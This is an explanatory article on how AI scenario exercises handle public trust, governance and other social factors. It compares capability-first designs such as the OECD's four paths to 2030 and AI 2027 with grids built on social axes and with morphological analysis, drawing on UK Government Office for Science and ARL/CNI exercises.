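# Social, cultural and governance uncertainties in scenario exercises about AI

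## What a scenario exercise is, and how a social factor becomes a variable

A scenario exercise describes several futures so that an organisation can test its plans against each of them. Governments, companies and research groups run such exercises about artificial intelligence (AI). The futures differ in what the technology can do, but also in how far people trust AI systems, what governments permit, who loses work, and what people believe an AI system to be. Test scores and measurements of computing power are not enough to predict these social factors, and the designers of exercises disagree about how to represent them.

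In a scenario exercise, a scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which its writers offer as a test for plans rather than a prediction. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual product as a small set of contrasting scenarios, each showing a plausible future and how it would affect the organisation's surroundings.

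### Scenarios and forecasts

Forecasters project past trends forward. They may vary an assumption such as economic growth to get a high, a medium and a low result, but the model keeps one fixed view of how the system operates. The UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) argues that these projections become unreliable over long periods because the system itself changes.

Pierre Wack, who had run scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are right often enough for managers to rely on them, but fail at the big shifts, when a good forecast would be most useful. He gave the example of 1982, when the US economy shrank by 1.8 per cent. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters had been growth of 2.1 per cent.

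Some scenario planners therefore refuse to attach probabilities to their scenarios. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, which sets out the approach that Oxford University teaches to executives, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017) ask for plausibility instead, and they regard best-case and worst-case scenarios as forecasts in disguise. They argue that probabilities rest on past frequencies, and that in turbulent conditions the relevant past may not exist. But they define "plausible" as neither too improbable nor too familiar, so their method still requires a rough sense of the odds. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* treats plausibility as a virtue, but warns planners against keeping to the most probable behaviour, because real events often look implausible beforehand and sometimes even afterwards.

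### From nuclear strategy to oil

Chermack and colleagues report that the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, took up scenario planning in the 1950s. At RAND, Herman Kahn wrote about possible futures as stories narrated by people living in them. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the technique from American thermonuclear defence projects into company planning from the late 1960s.

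Shell's early trial in France already included a governance factor. Wack was then working for the group's French company, under a national oil regime that favoured French firms. His team took two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would liberalise the regime or keep it, and combined them into four scenarios. The result disappointed them because crossing two obvious uncertainties produced obvious and conflicting strategies, and gave managers little help with decisions.

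Shell's planners then tried to separate the real uncertainties from what Wack called predetermined elements. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, the towns downstream can expect trouble within days. To do this sorting, his team studied national interests and values closely. One 1972 scenario assumed that oil producers would pump as much as the consuming countries wanted and bank money they had no way to spend, while inflation reduced its value. Wack called this "a kind of Western cultural imperialism" because it projected the consumers' values onto the producers.

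He said the scenarios prepared Shell's management for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its date. He also admitted that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had really acted on the 1972 scenarios. Because he ran the work himself, the admission is easier to believe than the claim of success.

### The usual steps

Planners have since turned the method into a routine, with many variations. They begin with a focal question, which fixes what the exercise is about and how far ahead it looks. Its width matters: a team that asks about the future of the car, the Government Office for Science warns, is likely to miss wider shifts in how people get about. Scanning comes next. The team collects signs of change from journals, interviews, newspapers and social media, and draws up a list of factors, meaning anything that may shape the future under study. (Practitioners often call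 them drivers or driving forces.)

Participants then place each factor on a grid according to how much it matters for the question and how uncertain its outcome is. If a factor is important and its outcome fairly clear, the organisation should act on it. Factors that participants judge highly important and highly uncertain are critical uncertainties, which planners use to differentiate the scenarios. They choose two or more, work out how each might turn out, write a narrative for each resulting future, and test their plans against all of these narratives.

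The Government Office for Science's *Net zero society* (2024) records how a social factor went through this sequence. In early 2022, 35 participants from government, business and academia scored drivers of social change from +4 to −4, once for importance (how much each might alter UK emissions or energy use by 2050) and once for uncertainty. More renewable electricity, for instance, was very important, but trends and existing policy already made its direction clear, so it could not distinguish one future from another. "Social cohesion and institutional trust" was both important and uncertain. It became one of two axes, each a line between two plausible extremes. Economic growth and technological progress became the other. The axes produced four futures, including a Slow Lane Society and an Atomised Society. Modellers then worked out how each could meet the emissions targets, and at what cost.

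The designers put cohesion and trust on one axis, but a society can have one without the other. A close-knit society may distrust its government, for example, and the grid has no separate place for that future.

Testing plans justifies the rest of the work. Ramírez and colleagues report that managers at the engine maker Rolls-Royce, which went from twelve draft scenarios to three, had to consider how each of the three futures would affect an investment proposal, and that the company rejected proposals that left this out. By contrast, most of the 24 large Australian companies in a study summarised by Chermack and colleagues gave little detail on how their published climate scenarios had informed their strategy.

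### How social matters get onto the list

Engineers in a group tend to list technologies, and planners use checklists to correct for that. The simplest, PEST, dates from the 1960s and has political, economic, social and technological headings. STEEP adds the environment, PESTLE adds the environment and the law, and STEEPV adds the environment and values. The Government Office for Science treats these as versions of one approach. It also suggests counting the items under each heading during scanning, so that a team notices when technology dominates. The McGuinness Institute (2025), a New Zealand think tank, uses STEEP+C, which adds culture.

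The extra letter is useful because it gives values or culture a separate heading, which somebody then has to fill. If the only heading is "social", a team can list population ageing and shorter working hours and consider the topic covered.

The headings overlap, so it helps to separate four kinds of factor. Social factors concern how people live and behave, and how many do so, such as how many people turn to a chatbot for company. Cultural factors concern language, beliefs, values and norms, such as whether people regard that chatbot as a tool or as someone they owe consideration. The McGuinness Institute puts politics and governance under a single heading, but an AI exercise often needs to separate them, because a country can have fierce political disputes about AI and hardly any governance of it. Politics concerns who holds power and what they want to do with it, such as whether a party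 can win votes by promising to slow AI down. Governance consists of the laws, agreements, institutions and company rules that steer how AI is built and used. One governance factor is whether a developer must let an outside auditor examine a model before release.

A checklist does not show which factors the organisation could change. To show this, Ramírez and colleagues divide an organisation's surroundings into two layers, a distinction they trace to Fred Emery and Eric Trist in 1965. The transactional environment consists of the parties the organisation deals with, such as suppliers, customers, competitors and partners. The contextual environment includes everything beyond its direct influence. In the Oxford view, scenarios explore how the contextual layer might transform the transactional one. It seems to follow that an organisation's own choices should be among the plans tested against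 the scenarios, not part of the scenarios themselves.

Whether a factor is context or a decision depends on who is planning. A rule that obliges AI developers to accept audits is context for a hospital that buys their software, but a decision for the ministry that drafts the rule. For a large developer it is partly both, since the developer can lobby. The Government Office for Science's *Driver Mapping* worksheet includes an exercise in which participants map their influence over each driver, but only as a ten-minute extra "if you have more time". The exercise is probably worth keeping for a government or an AI company that is planning around AI governance.

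### Public trust in AI, handled five ways

Suppose public trust in AI is on the list. The team can handle it in five ways, which correspond roughly to the five approaches that follow.

A scenario exercise can hold trust constant, so that people in every scenario trust AI about as much as they do today. That is reasonable if trust matters little to the question, or if the team expects it not to change. An exercise led by AI capability may also do this deliberately, to study the technology first. Often, though, trust is held constant without anyone having argued for it, as part of what Ramirez, Lang and colleagues call a "ghost scenario", the future that an organisation's present strategy takes for granted. Their paper, *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, describes an exercise in early 2025 at the British arm of the insurer Unum, whose executives had mostly extended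 current trends and assumed that AI would disrupt employment moderately.

The team can instead turn trust into a variable by giving it two or more states, such as high and low. Unum's planners did this with other factors. They handed out cards with opposed statements, such as that AI creates high-skilled jobs and that it displaces workers widely, and asked groups to map a sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a particular set of outcomes by 2040. Two critical uncertainties shaped the resulting scenarios: AI's effect on the demand for workers, and the level of government intervention, especially in the labour market. Planners with two variables can cross them as axes. With more, they can use morphological analysis, which lists every combination of states and removes those with an incompatible pair.

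If the team has already fixed how capable AI becomes and how many serious accidents it causes, it can also derive trust from those variables, so that many accidents mean little trust. Exercises that start from technology bring in social factors this way. In a systems map, a diagram of factors and the causal links between them, trust has many causes and affects them in turn. For example, a distrustful public may press for rules that slow the adoption of AI.

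In a game, participants play governments and companies, and public trust rises or falls with what they do, so nobody needs to set its level beforehand. A minister who conceals an accident in one round may face a hostile public in the next. The designers give up control over which futures appear, and the results depend a good deal on who plays.

Finally, the team can ask what trust means to the people concerned. One patient trusts a diagnostic system because her own doctor uses it. Another relies on the same system every month but resents the company behind it, and would not call this "trust". Researchers who favour this treatment work with stories, interviews and images of the future, and doubt that a scale from low to high preserves what matters in them.

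### What a state needs

Trust has to be defined before "high trust" and "low trust" can be used as states, because participants may have different things in mind. The definition should specify who is doing the trusting and what they trust. A person may believe a chatbot's answers and distrust the firm that runs it, or distrust both and count on the regulator. The Government Office for Science asks for short phrases that include the nature of the change, and prefers "Sustained economic growth in China" to "The Economy". This advice matters even before anyone draws an axis, because if half the group is thinking of products and the other half of companies, their scores for uncertainty do not measure the same thing.

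A state also needs a date, because trust might collapse after an accident in 2028 and recover by 2035, and "low trust" would then describe only part of that future. The time horizon also helps determine whether a factor can vary at all. Beliefs about which beings deserve moral concern may hardly change in three years but change a great deal in thirty, so designers who look only a few years ahead will tend to treat culture as a constant, however important they think it is. The Government Office for Science recommends a horizon of at least five years, and generally a minimum of ten to twenty. Rolls-Royce chose 2040 because that year lay beyond both its 20-year technology scanning and the launch dates of its planned products. Unum also looked to 2040, a decade past the end of its strategy. Designers of AI exercises feel pressure to use shorter horizons, because the technology may change a great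 deal within a year or two.

The bounds, the two ends of the line, should mark opposite extremes of the uncertainty, and neither has to be the good end. If they are too close together, the scenarios resemble one another and test very little. If one of them is absurd, managers can dismiss every scenario on that side. Bounds can also hide a second variable. The Government Office for Science's example sets "high and steady" productivity growth against "low and fluctuating" growth, which changes the level and the steadiness together and leaves no clear place for high but fluctuating growth.

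To make trust usable as a variable, a team might define it as the share of British adults who, in 2035, would accept a decision about their own medical treatment from an AI system without a doctor's review. The bounds could be, for illustration, one in twenty and two in three. Everyone in the workshop can then argue about the same thing, but it is much narrower than the public trust they started with. To cover the rest, the team has to add more variables or handle trust in one of the other ways.

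## The case for letting AI capability lead and society follow

Scenario designers who would rather not define public trust, or who doubt that anyone can foresee it, can start from the technology. They distinguish their scenarios by capability, meaning what AI systems can do, and treat most social change as a consequence to work out afterwards.

One good reason to let AI capability lead in a scenario exercise is that it can be measured, so planning teams that disagree about politics can still start from the same number. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses tasks for which it knows how long a human takes. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, report that this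 horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that the pace may since have picked up.

Capability also limits what can happen in society, because a country can only adopt systems that exist. If no model can do an accountant's job, no government has to deal with accountants losing their jobs to AI, whatever its voters think of the technology. Some dangers also arise before anyone adopts a system. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a model that can help design dangerous pathogens, which is worrying as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it.

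Varying only AI capability keeps the number of scenarios small. One variable with four states gives four scenarios. If a team adds public trust, regulation and international cooperation, with only two states each, the scenario space (all the combinations of states) grows to 32, and few ministers will read that many. A short list on a single scale also lets different departments plan against the same futures. The UK Government Office for Science offers its *AI Scenarios 2030* for a similar purpose, as a shared baseline for thinking across government.

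### The OECD's four paths to 2030

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member governments, published a nearly pure example of this approach in February 2026. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths, named after the pace of progress, and assign them no probabilities. They reviewed research available up to October 2025, interviewed nine specialists chosen for their knowledge of computer science or robotics, and extended existing trends.

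To describe each path, they score AI systems from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities, where 5 means roughly human level. The abilities include language, problem solving, creativity, memory and learning, vision, handling physical objects, and social interaction. The social interaction score measures whether a machine can follow a conversation among several people, not how those people feel about the machine.

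| Path | Leading AI systems in 2030 | What people still do | Length of software task completed half the time | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quick at short, clearly defined tasks, but still unreliable | Give detailed prompts, supply context, check the work | 4 hours | 2 to 3, as in late 2024 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for computer work that takes a person hours or days | Define tasks, review important decisions | 2 days | 2 to 4 |
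| Progress continues | Able to do many digital professional tasks that take a person about a month | Set directions and limits | 24 days | 3 to 4 |
| Progress accelerates | As good as people or better at most or all cognitive tasks | Collaborate where necessary | Over a month | 4 to 5 |

Hobbs and colleagues base the task lengths on simple assumptions about the trend. If progress stalls, the lengths level off at double the 2025 estimate. If it continues, they keep doubling at the current rate. If it slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer, and if it accelerates, each comes 10 per cent faster.

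Those percentages compound, so they matter more than they seem to. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 30 per cent longer than the one before, five doublings take a little over five years, and the task length grows 32-fold. At a steady seven months, task length doubles nine times in the same period, a factor of about 500. If each doubling is instead a tenth shorter than the last, it doubles 22 times, a factor of millions. The OECD team sensibly gives only "more than one month" for that path. The starting points of the four paths are measured, but most of the distance between them comes from an assumption about the rate.

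Still, readers can check these figures against events, and one already looks too low. Sarma and colleagues note that METR's December 2025 evaluation put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at nearly five hours. That exceeds the four hours at which software tasks level off in the stalled future, and the evaluation came two months before the OECD published its figures. This doesn't refute the whole path, since progress could stop a little higher up, and the OECD authors call their estimates indicative. But an error in a scenario about public trust would be hard to detect so soon.

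The factors that drive the paths are also mostly technical. Developers have more than quadrupled the computing power behind leading models each year since 2010, and Hobbs and colleagues think this growth could continue until about 2030, when electricity supply may begin to restrict it. They are less sure about other technical factors. Training models to reason works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can easily check the answer, but may not carry over to messier work. Models still learn very little from use after release, and nobody knows how much AI systems will speed up the development of better ones.

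In the stalled future, these sources of progress run out, much as passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after about 1960. In the accelerating future, they reinforce each other, and progress resembles that of DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially as new methods arrived. The specialists interviewed mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, though all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

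### What the OECD leaves outside

Hobbs and colleagues treat social factors mainly as things that might change the pace of AI progress. They list regulation, economic conditions, adoption, public opinion, and who owns and governs AI development. They say that both the direction and the size of these influences are uncertain, and refer readers to an earlier OECD paper on governance. They mention a collapse in investment, public caution, and policies that stop development on purpose or by accident as possible causes of a stall.

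But they add that technical limits could also produce a stall while investment stays high and society broadly accepts AI, and that rapid progress could coincide with slow adoption and falling acceptance. Public acceptance can therefore be high or low on the same path, so a planner can't infer it from the path alone.

The paper also has eight variants, two for each path. In one, "Forgetful AI", systems reason well but cannot durably learn anything new. In another, "Digital-Only AI", they are good at office work but poor at physical tasks. All eight vary the mix of machine abilities. None covers a future with strict licensing, for example, or one in which a few firms own nearly all the computing power. A labour ministry reading the paper would learn what robots can do outside warehouses in 2030 but almost nothing about who has lost jobs to them.

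Covering only AI capability is reasonable if someone else supplies the social assumptions. The OECD team meant to give governments a starting point for analysing impacts, and governments can add their own assumptions about jobs or trust to each scenario. The danger is that they add none and imagine today's society with more capable AI.

### AI 2027 as a single storyline

A team can also put capability first and write one story in detail, as Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors did in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Sarma and colleagues describe the story as following one course, from the AI systems of the time through rapid gains to systems that automate AI research. They regard it as the most detailed public statement of what they call the scaling maximalist position. People who hold this position expect that more computing power, applied to roughly the current designs and combined with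 AI-assisted research, will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the late 2020s or early 2030s. In the RAND review, AGI mainly means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

A storyline shows its causal steps more clearly than four separate endpoints do. The OECD's accelerating path includes about a sentence on AI systems helping to develop AI. A story has to give that step a date and a place in the sequence of events, so a reader who disagrees can point to the step that seems wrong. Governments and the public are also harder to leave out, because readers will want to know what they were doing in the meantime.

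*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the race to build more powerful systems continues and one in which it slows down. Although technology drives the scenario from the start, which ending occurs depends on governance, because people have to decide to slow down.

So much detail makes the whole story unlikely, even when each part is believable. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. This is a serious problem if a government prepares only for that story, but not if readers use it to think through how one thing might lead to another.

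Sarma and colleagues report that by late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his own timeline from about 2027 to about 2030. They see this as a healthy response to evidence and think the difference matters little in practice to decision-makers.

The sequence of capabilities in a scenario could probably start three years later and look much the same. The political events are harder to postpone. The United States holds a presidential election in November 2028, so an administration that nobody could name in 2025 would handle a crisis in 2030, perhaps under laws that did not exist in 2025. Scenario writers who delay the technology therefore have to reconsider how everyone reacts to it.

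### Capability, deployment and transformation

The RAND review is mostly about forecasts of AGI, but its most useful idea for scenario designers is a distinction between three stages. (The review has an unusual history. Large language models wrote most of the first draft from the researchers' outlines, and the researchers then checked and revised it. They say that it is not a systematic review, and it is best to read it as a guide to a debate.)

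In the first stage, some system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment follows when organisations build the capability into widely used products or everyday work. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries are large enough to measure. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because their predictions concern different stages.

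They call the disagreement over how long the gaps last the diffusion dispute. For the slow side they cite, among others, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Firms have to reorganise, regulators have to approve products, courts have to decide who is liable, and anything physical needs factories and robots. Workers and voters may also resist. On this view, the number of people who have signed up for a chatbot is a poor measure of how deeply an economy depends on it.

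Those who expect rapid diffusion answer that software, unlike electricity, doesn't need new wiring. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Competition also pushes companies and countries to adopt AI. Their main argument is that a sufficiently capable AI system, which does not exist yet, could learn a firm's procedures on the job and solve the problems that hold up its own adoption. In that case, the history of electricity is a poor guide.

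The evidence in the review is mixed. A study of the Danish labour market found minimal effects up to early 2024. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Both results concern systems much weaker than those of 2026, so they do not refute a claim about far more capable ones. The trial does give planners a reason to distrust surveys of how useful people find AI. Sarma and colleagues doubt that more evidence of this kind will gradually settle the dispute. It may not be settled until we see much more capable systems face real obstacles.

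### Forecasts as a way to structure scenarios

The RAND paper therefore advises decision-makers to stop arguing about the exact year of AGI and use forecasts to structure scenarios. It compares this with defence planning, in which military staff prepare for a crisis over Taiwan because it is plausible and would have grave consequences, without waiting for everyone to agree on how likely it is. Planners should likewise plan for futures in which AGI arrives early, especially those for which nobody has prepared.

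They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions. A minister who knows that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change the odds. A more useful forecast would show how the path would differ under another investment plan or diplomatic agreement. This departs from the OECD's design because it lets policy vary between scenarios.

The three stages help a government decide what to watch. For security measures, Sarma and colleagues recommend watching demonstrated capabilities. Support for research should continue whatever the timeline. For jobs and education, governments can mostly respond to effects they observe, such as falling wages or layoffs in particular occupations. If that is right, capability should lead in only some exercises.

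### Whether society follows at any fixed rate

The main objection to the capability-first approach is that the gaps between the stages vary. If they were constant, a scenario designer could put capability first and lose very little, because planners could add a fixed delay of, say, five years to estimate when society would feel the effects of a new capability. On the OECD's third path, AI systems can do a month of professional work on a computer. Hospitals and law firms in one country might adopt these systems within two years, while liability rules and professional bodies in another keep them out for twenty. The two governments would face very different problems even though their countries are on the same path.

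Ranking the paths by AI capability may not even rank them by how much society changes. On the OECD's stalled path, companies keep adopting the AI systems they already have. By 2030, a society that had spent five years absorbing 2025's technology could have changed more than one that had much better systems and refused to use them. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues identify a camp of experts, the economic skeptics, who may expect AGI as soon as anyone does but disagree with others about what happens next. They treat that disagreement as a separate dimension from the date of AGI, and a single capability scale would leave it out.

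Society also influences AI capability. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring the predicted systems sooner. A public backlash or new regulation could slow development, or help bring on another of the long slumps that researchers call AI "winters". Governments don't reliably respond to what AI systems can do. Models have passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, yet the RAND paper observes that no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically.

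Defenders of the capability-first approach can accept most of this and still object to the remedy. A designer who adds public trust, strikes and a new treaty to a scenario adds three guesses, often with no clear way to show that they are wrong. The details also make the scenario more vivid, and readers tend to mistake vividness for likelihood. The RAND review lends this worry some support. It rates the robustness of trends in computing power as high and that of economic impact forecasts as low, because the disciplines disagree and nobody understands the speed of diffusion well.

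But the same ratings weaken the reply, because predictions of a specific date for AGI also rate low. More computing power does not guarantee a more capable system. Tests of capability also have problems. MMLU, a widely used test of expert knowledge, went from difficult to nearly useless in about three years. GPT-3 scored around 43 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, close to the human experts' 90. Models may also have seen the questions during training. We can check fairly well what AI systems can do now, but their abilities in 2030 are a guess too, though a better-informed one.

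Some social guesses can be checked. In 2030, people will be able to look up whether a country requires a licence for medical AI and what share of its hospitals use it. The reply is much stronger against a detailed story that describes a crowd's mood than against a few social states with clear definitions and dates.

Leaving out the social half of a scenario still involves guesswork, as unemployment insurance shows. Sarma and colleagues would let labour policy respond to job losses once they appear, but they add that governments have to start preparing before then, because funding, legislation and retraining places take years to arrange. A labour ministry that waits for evidence of how fast AI is spreading is in effect assuming that it will spread slowly.

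## Social and governance factors as axes to combine

A labour ministry can plan for both slow and fast adoption of AI instead of assuming one speed. If it also plans for both low and high public trust, combining these two axes gives four futures, including one in which people distrust AI but adoption is fast anyway. The scenario designers set each axis separately, so they don't have to derive that future from what AI systems can do.

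The trouble is that there are many social and governance factors, and the scenario space grows quickly with each one.

### A grid with society on both axes

*The ARL/CNI 2035 Scenarios* (2024) uses only two axes, both social. The Association of Research Libraries (ARL) and the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI) wanted to know how to achieve the full potential of AI in research by 2035. More than 300 of their members took part through focus groups, workshops and interviews. Leaders from a task force of people at universities and national libraries then identified four scenarios.

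The first axis, "societal intentionality of AI process and design", is the extent to which the people who design and introduce AI systems anticipate what society will need from them. The second axis is "societal adaptation of AI". Both axes run from limited to extensive.

AI capability differs a good deal between the four futures, although neither axis measures it. In Autonomous AI, systems advance knowledge well beyond what human researchers could achieve. In Technocratic AI, AI changes research fairly little, and most of the progress is in profitable, uncontroversial consumer products. Capability in these futures follows from the axes, whereas the OECD's paths start with the technology.

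The other two scenarios are Democratizing AI, in which careful design goes with wide use and growing public trust, and Divisive AI, in which hype leads people to adopt biased and faulty systems in a hurry. Divisive AI is hard to place on the second axis, adaptation, which ARL and CNI define as both the level of adoption and society's ability to adjust. Its rapid adoption would put it near the top of the axis, but society's poor adjustment would put it near the bottom. Separate axes for adoption and adjustment would have solved this, but the grid had no room for a third axis.

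ARL and CNI list 17 critical uncertainties that the four scenarios explore, among them trust, the policy environment, digital literacy, human agency and cultural memory. If each of these could take just two states, there would be 131,072 combinations, of which the grid shows four. The narratives describe the factors that aren't axes, and a table gives their end states in 2035, but each scenario combines them in only one way. In Democratizing AI, growing trust comes with balanced regulation, a digitally literate public and easing tensions with China. A library director whose plan works in that future can't tell which of these it depends on.

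The axes also leave open what kind of problem a scenario describes. A later ARL toolkit for library leaders renames three of the four scenarios, and Divisive AI becomes Laissez-Faire AI. The change shifts the emphasis from what happened to society to governments' failure to act. The new name is only partly accurate, because public outrage in this scenario occasionally produces hasty legislation, resulting in a patchwork of controls.

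Four futures may still be the right number for a leadership retreat, one of the uses ARL has in mind, because people can remember them and argue about them in an afternoon. Some factors may also stop being uncertain before anyone needs a finer grid. For example, according to the trade publication Knowledgespeak, ARL and CNI now treat the governance of AI systems that act on a researcher's behalf as an operational requirement rather than a matter for future planning.

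### Morphological analysis, step by step

Morphological analysis lets a team keep more variables without writing a story for every combination. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astronomer, developed it in the 1940s to search systematically through possible designs, such as types of jet engine. Tom Ritchey, a researcher in Sweden, later adapted it to policy problems, where hardly any variables have a natural unit of measurement.

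*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) is a small example from astronomy that includes political and social variables. It describes what human technology might look like in a thousand years, to give astronomers who search for alien technology a wider range of things to look for.

A team begins by stating its question and choosing variables. Haqq-Misra and colleagues adopt a rule that the variables should be independent of each other and also have many internal connections. These requirements are compatible if independence concerns definitions. Trust and regulation are independent in this sense because neither is part of the other's definition, although a change in one may well affect the other.

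Each variable then needs a short list of states, which together should cover every possibility. The researchers gave the world economy two states, one in which most resources are scarce and one in which most are unlimited. Politics has four: rule by one, by few, by all and by none. Society is either hierarchical, with power running mainly from the top down, or distributed, with power spread fairly equally. The researchers kept the states this abstract because present-day ideologies may not exist in a thousand years.

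The scenario space has 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations, many of which may make no sense. The team checks them by taking two states at a time, from different variables, and asking whether they can exist together, so it doesn't have to judge 16 whole societies. There are 20 such pairs: eight of an economy with a political system, four of an economy with a form of society, and eight of a political system with a form of society.

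The researchers scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). They had Anthropic's language model Claude draft arguments for and against each pair, which saved them a lot of time, but they had to correct some of its assessments by hand. They kept the pairs that scored 2 or 3 and rejected the other eight, including rule by one with a distributed society.

Any combination that contains a rejected pair then drops out, and only three of the 16 survived:

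- scarcity, rule by one and a hierarchical society
- scarcity, rule by few and a hierarchical society, which the researchers consider closest to the present
- plenty, rule by all and a distributed society

The last step is to select a few combinations that differ usefully from one another. This is necessary when a team has dozens left. The researchers had only three, so they kept them all and combined them with a separate set of technological futures, ending up with ten scenarios.

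With so few variables, checking pairs saves no work because there are more pairs than combinations. It saves work when there are more variables. The same researchers described technology with five variables, which gave 360 combinations but only 113 pairs. They rejected 50 pairs, which left 11 combinations. Six variables with five states each would give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

By the same arithmetic, each judgment has a large effect, since rejecting one pair removes a quarter of all the futures when there are five variables with two states each. The minimum score for keeping a pair also affects the result. Haqq-Misra and colleagues accepted a score of 2 for the political and social variables but required a 3 for the technology variables. They say that they made the criterion stricter, and the looser one would give a longer list of futures.

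Surprisingly, none of the three remaining combinations includes rule by none, a state that covers both the absence of organised world politics and its breakdown, and none combines plenty with hierarchy. Yet the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) describes something close to plenty with hierarchy in Take-Off, one of its 2026 scenarios. In that scenario's outlook to 2040, AI brings material abundance, and most of it goes to the people who control computing power, energy and capital. Such a society might not last for a thousand years, which is a reason to leave it out of a study with a very long horizon, but that doesn't make plenty and hierarchy contradictory.

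### Grounds for rejecting a pair

Haqq-Misra and colleagues use a consistency check to remove combinations that are contradictory, impossible or just unlikely. Ritchey's version of the method separates logical, empirical and value-based grounds for rejecting a pair, and teams working with social variables have good reason to do the same.

A team rejects a pair of states on logical grounds when the two contradict each other by definition. For example, "No organisation uses AI" can't be combined with "AI has replaced a third of office workers", and no new evidence could change this.

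A team rejects a pair of conditions on empirical grounds when the combination is logically possible but conflicts with what we know about the world. For example, GO-Science expects ownership of very capable AI to be concentrated, because developing it takes so much computing power and data. A team might therefore reject the pair of very capable AI and many competing developers. It would have to reconsider if somebody found a much cheaper way to build such systems.

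In a value-based rejection, the team excludes a pair that could occur, either because they consider it unacceptable or because they don't want to plan for it. For example, an interior ministry might refuse to consider a future in which AI works well and the government has stopped holding elections.

It isn't always obvious which ground applies. Haqq-Misra and colleagues define a distributed society as one with an egalitarian distribution of power, so the objection to combining it with rule by one person is close to logical. If "distributed" only meant that people organised their work and neighbourhoods without bosses, a dictator might rule such a society for quite some time. Whether he could is an empirical question on which historians might disagree.

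Most rejections of social pairs are probably empirical, because few social states rule each other out by definition. They rest on generalisations about how people and governments behave, and these have exceptions. A team that records its reason for each rejection knows which ones to re-examine in two years. Recording the reasons also makes it harder for anyone to pass off a future they dislike as impossible.

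Even careful judgments about which pairs of outcomes are compatible can miss conflicts among three or more. Suppose that most voters strongly oppose AI, the government does what most voters want, and businesses adopt AI very fast. Any two of these can go together, but it is hard to see how all three could for long.

The check also compares only end states, so it ignores how a society reached them. GO-Science notes that weak security, meaning AI systems that malfunction or that criminals can easily exploit, may push countries to cooperate. In Augmented Growth, another of its 2026 scenarios, dangerous incidents lead to shared safety standards, and by 2030 both security and cooperation are high. Checking the 2030 states would show that they are compatible, but not that dangerous incidents led to them. Cross-impact balance provides more detail than a verdict of compatible or incompatible, because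 it scores how much each state favours or hinders the others.

### The UK exercise of 2023

The Government Office for Science developed its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) by combining workshops with morphological analysis. It produced them in a hurry in 2023 to have them ready for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and reviews.

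The team started with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, level and distribution of use, and the geopolitical context. It treated each as an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. It then tested every outcome against every other and removed combinations it found particularly implausible or incoherent. Experts voted on the 13 that remained, and the office settled on five that it judged diverse and interesting enough.

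If the team ruled out combinations only by rejecting pairs of outcomes, it must have rejected at least three pairs, since two can remove no more than 16 of the 32 combinations. It may not have needed many more, so a few judgments about which outcomes can go together probably eliminated over half the combinations. The chapter on method doesn't list these judgments or the reasons for them, so another government that wanted to reuse the exercise would have to make its own.

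It makes sense for experts to vote for diverse and interesting futures, but the vote is not evidence of which futures are likely, and it may favour dramatic ones.

The Government Office for Science also decided in advance to include no largely favourable scenario. Most of the experts it spoke to thought a good outcome would need action by policymakers, and the office had kept new UK policies out of the scenarios so that readers could test their own. As a result, none of the five scenarios scores above 3 for global cooperation, one of the axes that the office scored from 1 to 5. The office says explicitly that a more positive future is plausible, so the lack of higher scores reflects the purpose of the scenarios and does not show that experts found close cooperation implausible.

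The 2023 exercise included public opinion, but awkwardly, as part of its axis for the level and distribution of AI use. At the high end, AI is part of many daily activities, companies tell people when they are using it, governments and businesses ask for the public's views, and all of this contributes to positive feelings about AI. At the low end, people use AI less, companies hide it, nobody asks for the public's views, and feelings are negative.

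Those are at least three different things. People may use AI all day because their employer insists on it, and resent it, or they may think well of it but rarely need it. The Government Office for Science called its two-ended axes "an unrealistically binary simplification" and put some of the complexity back when it wrote the narratives. AI Disrupts the Workforce, for instance, combines a middling score of 3 for use with a strong public backlash. By then, though, it had already reduced the 32 combinations to 13, and none of the 32 had paired heavy use with public hostility.

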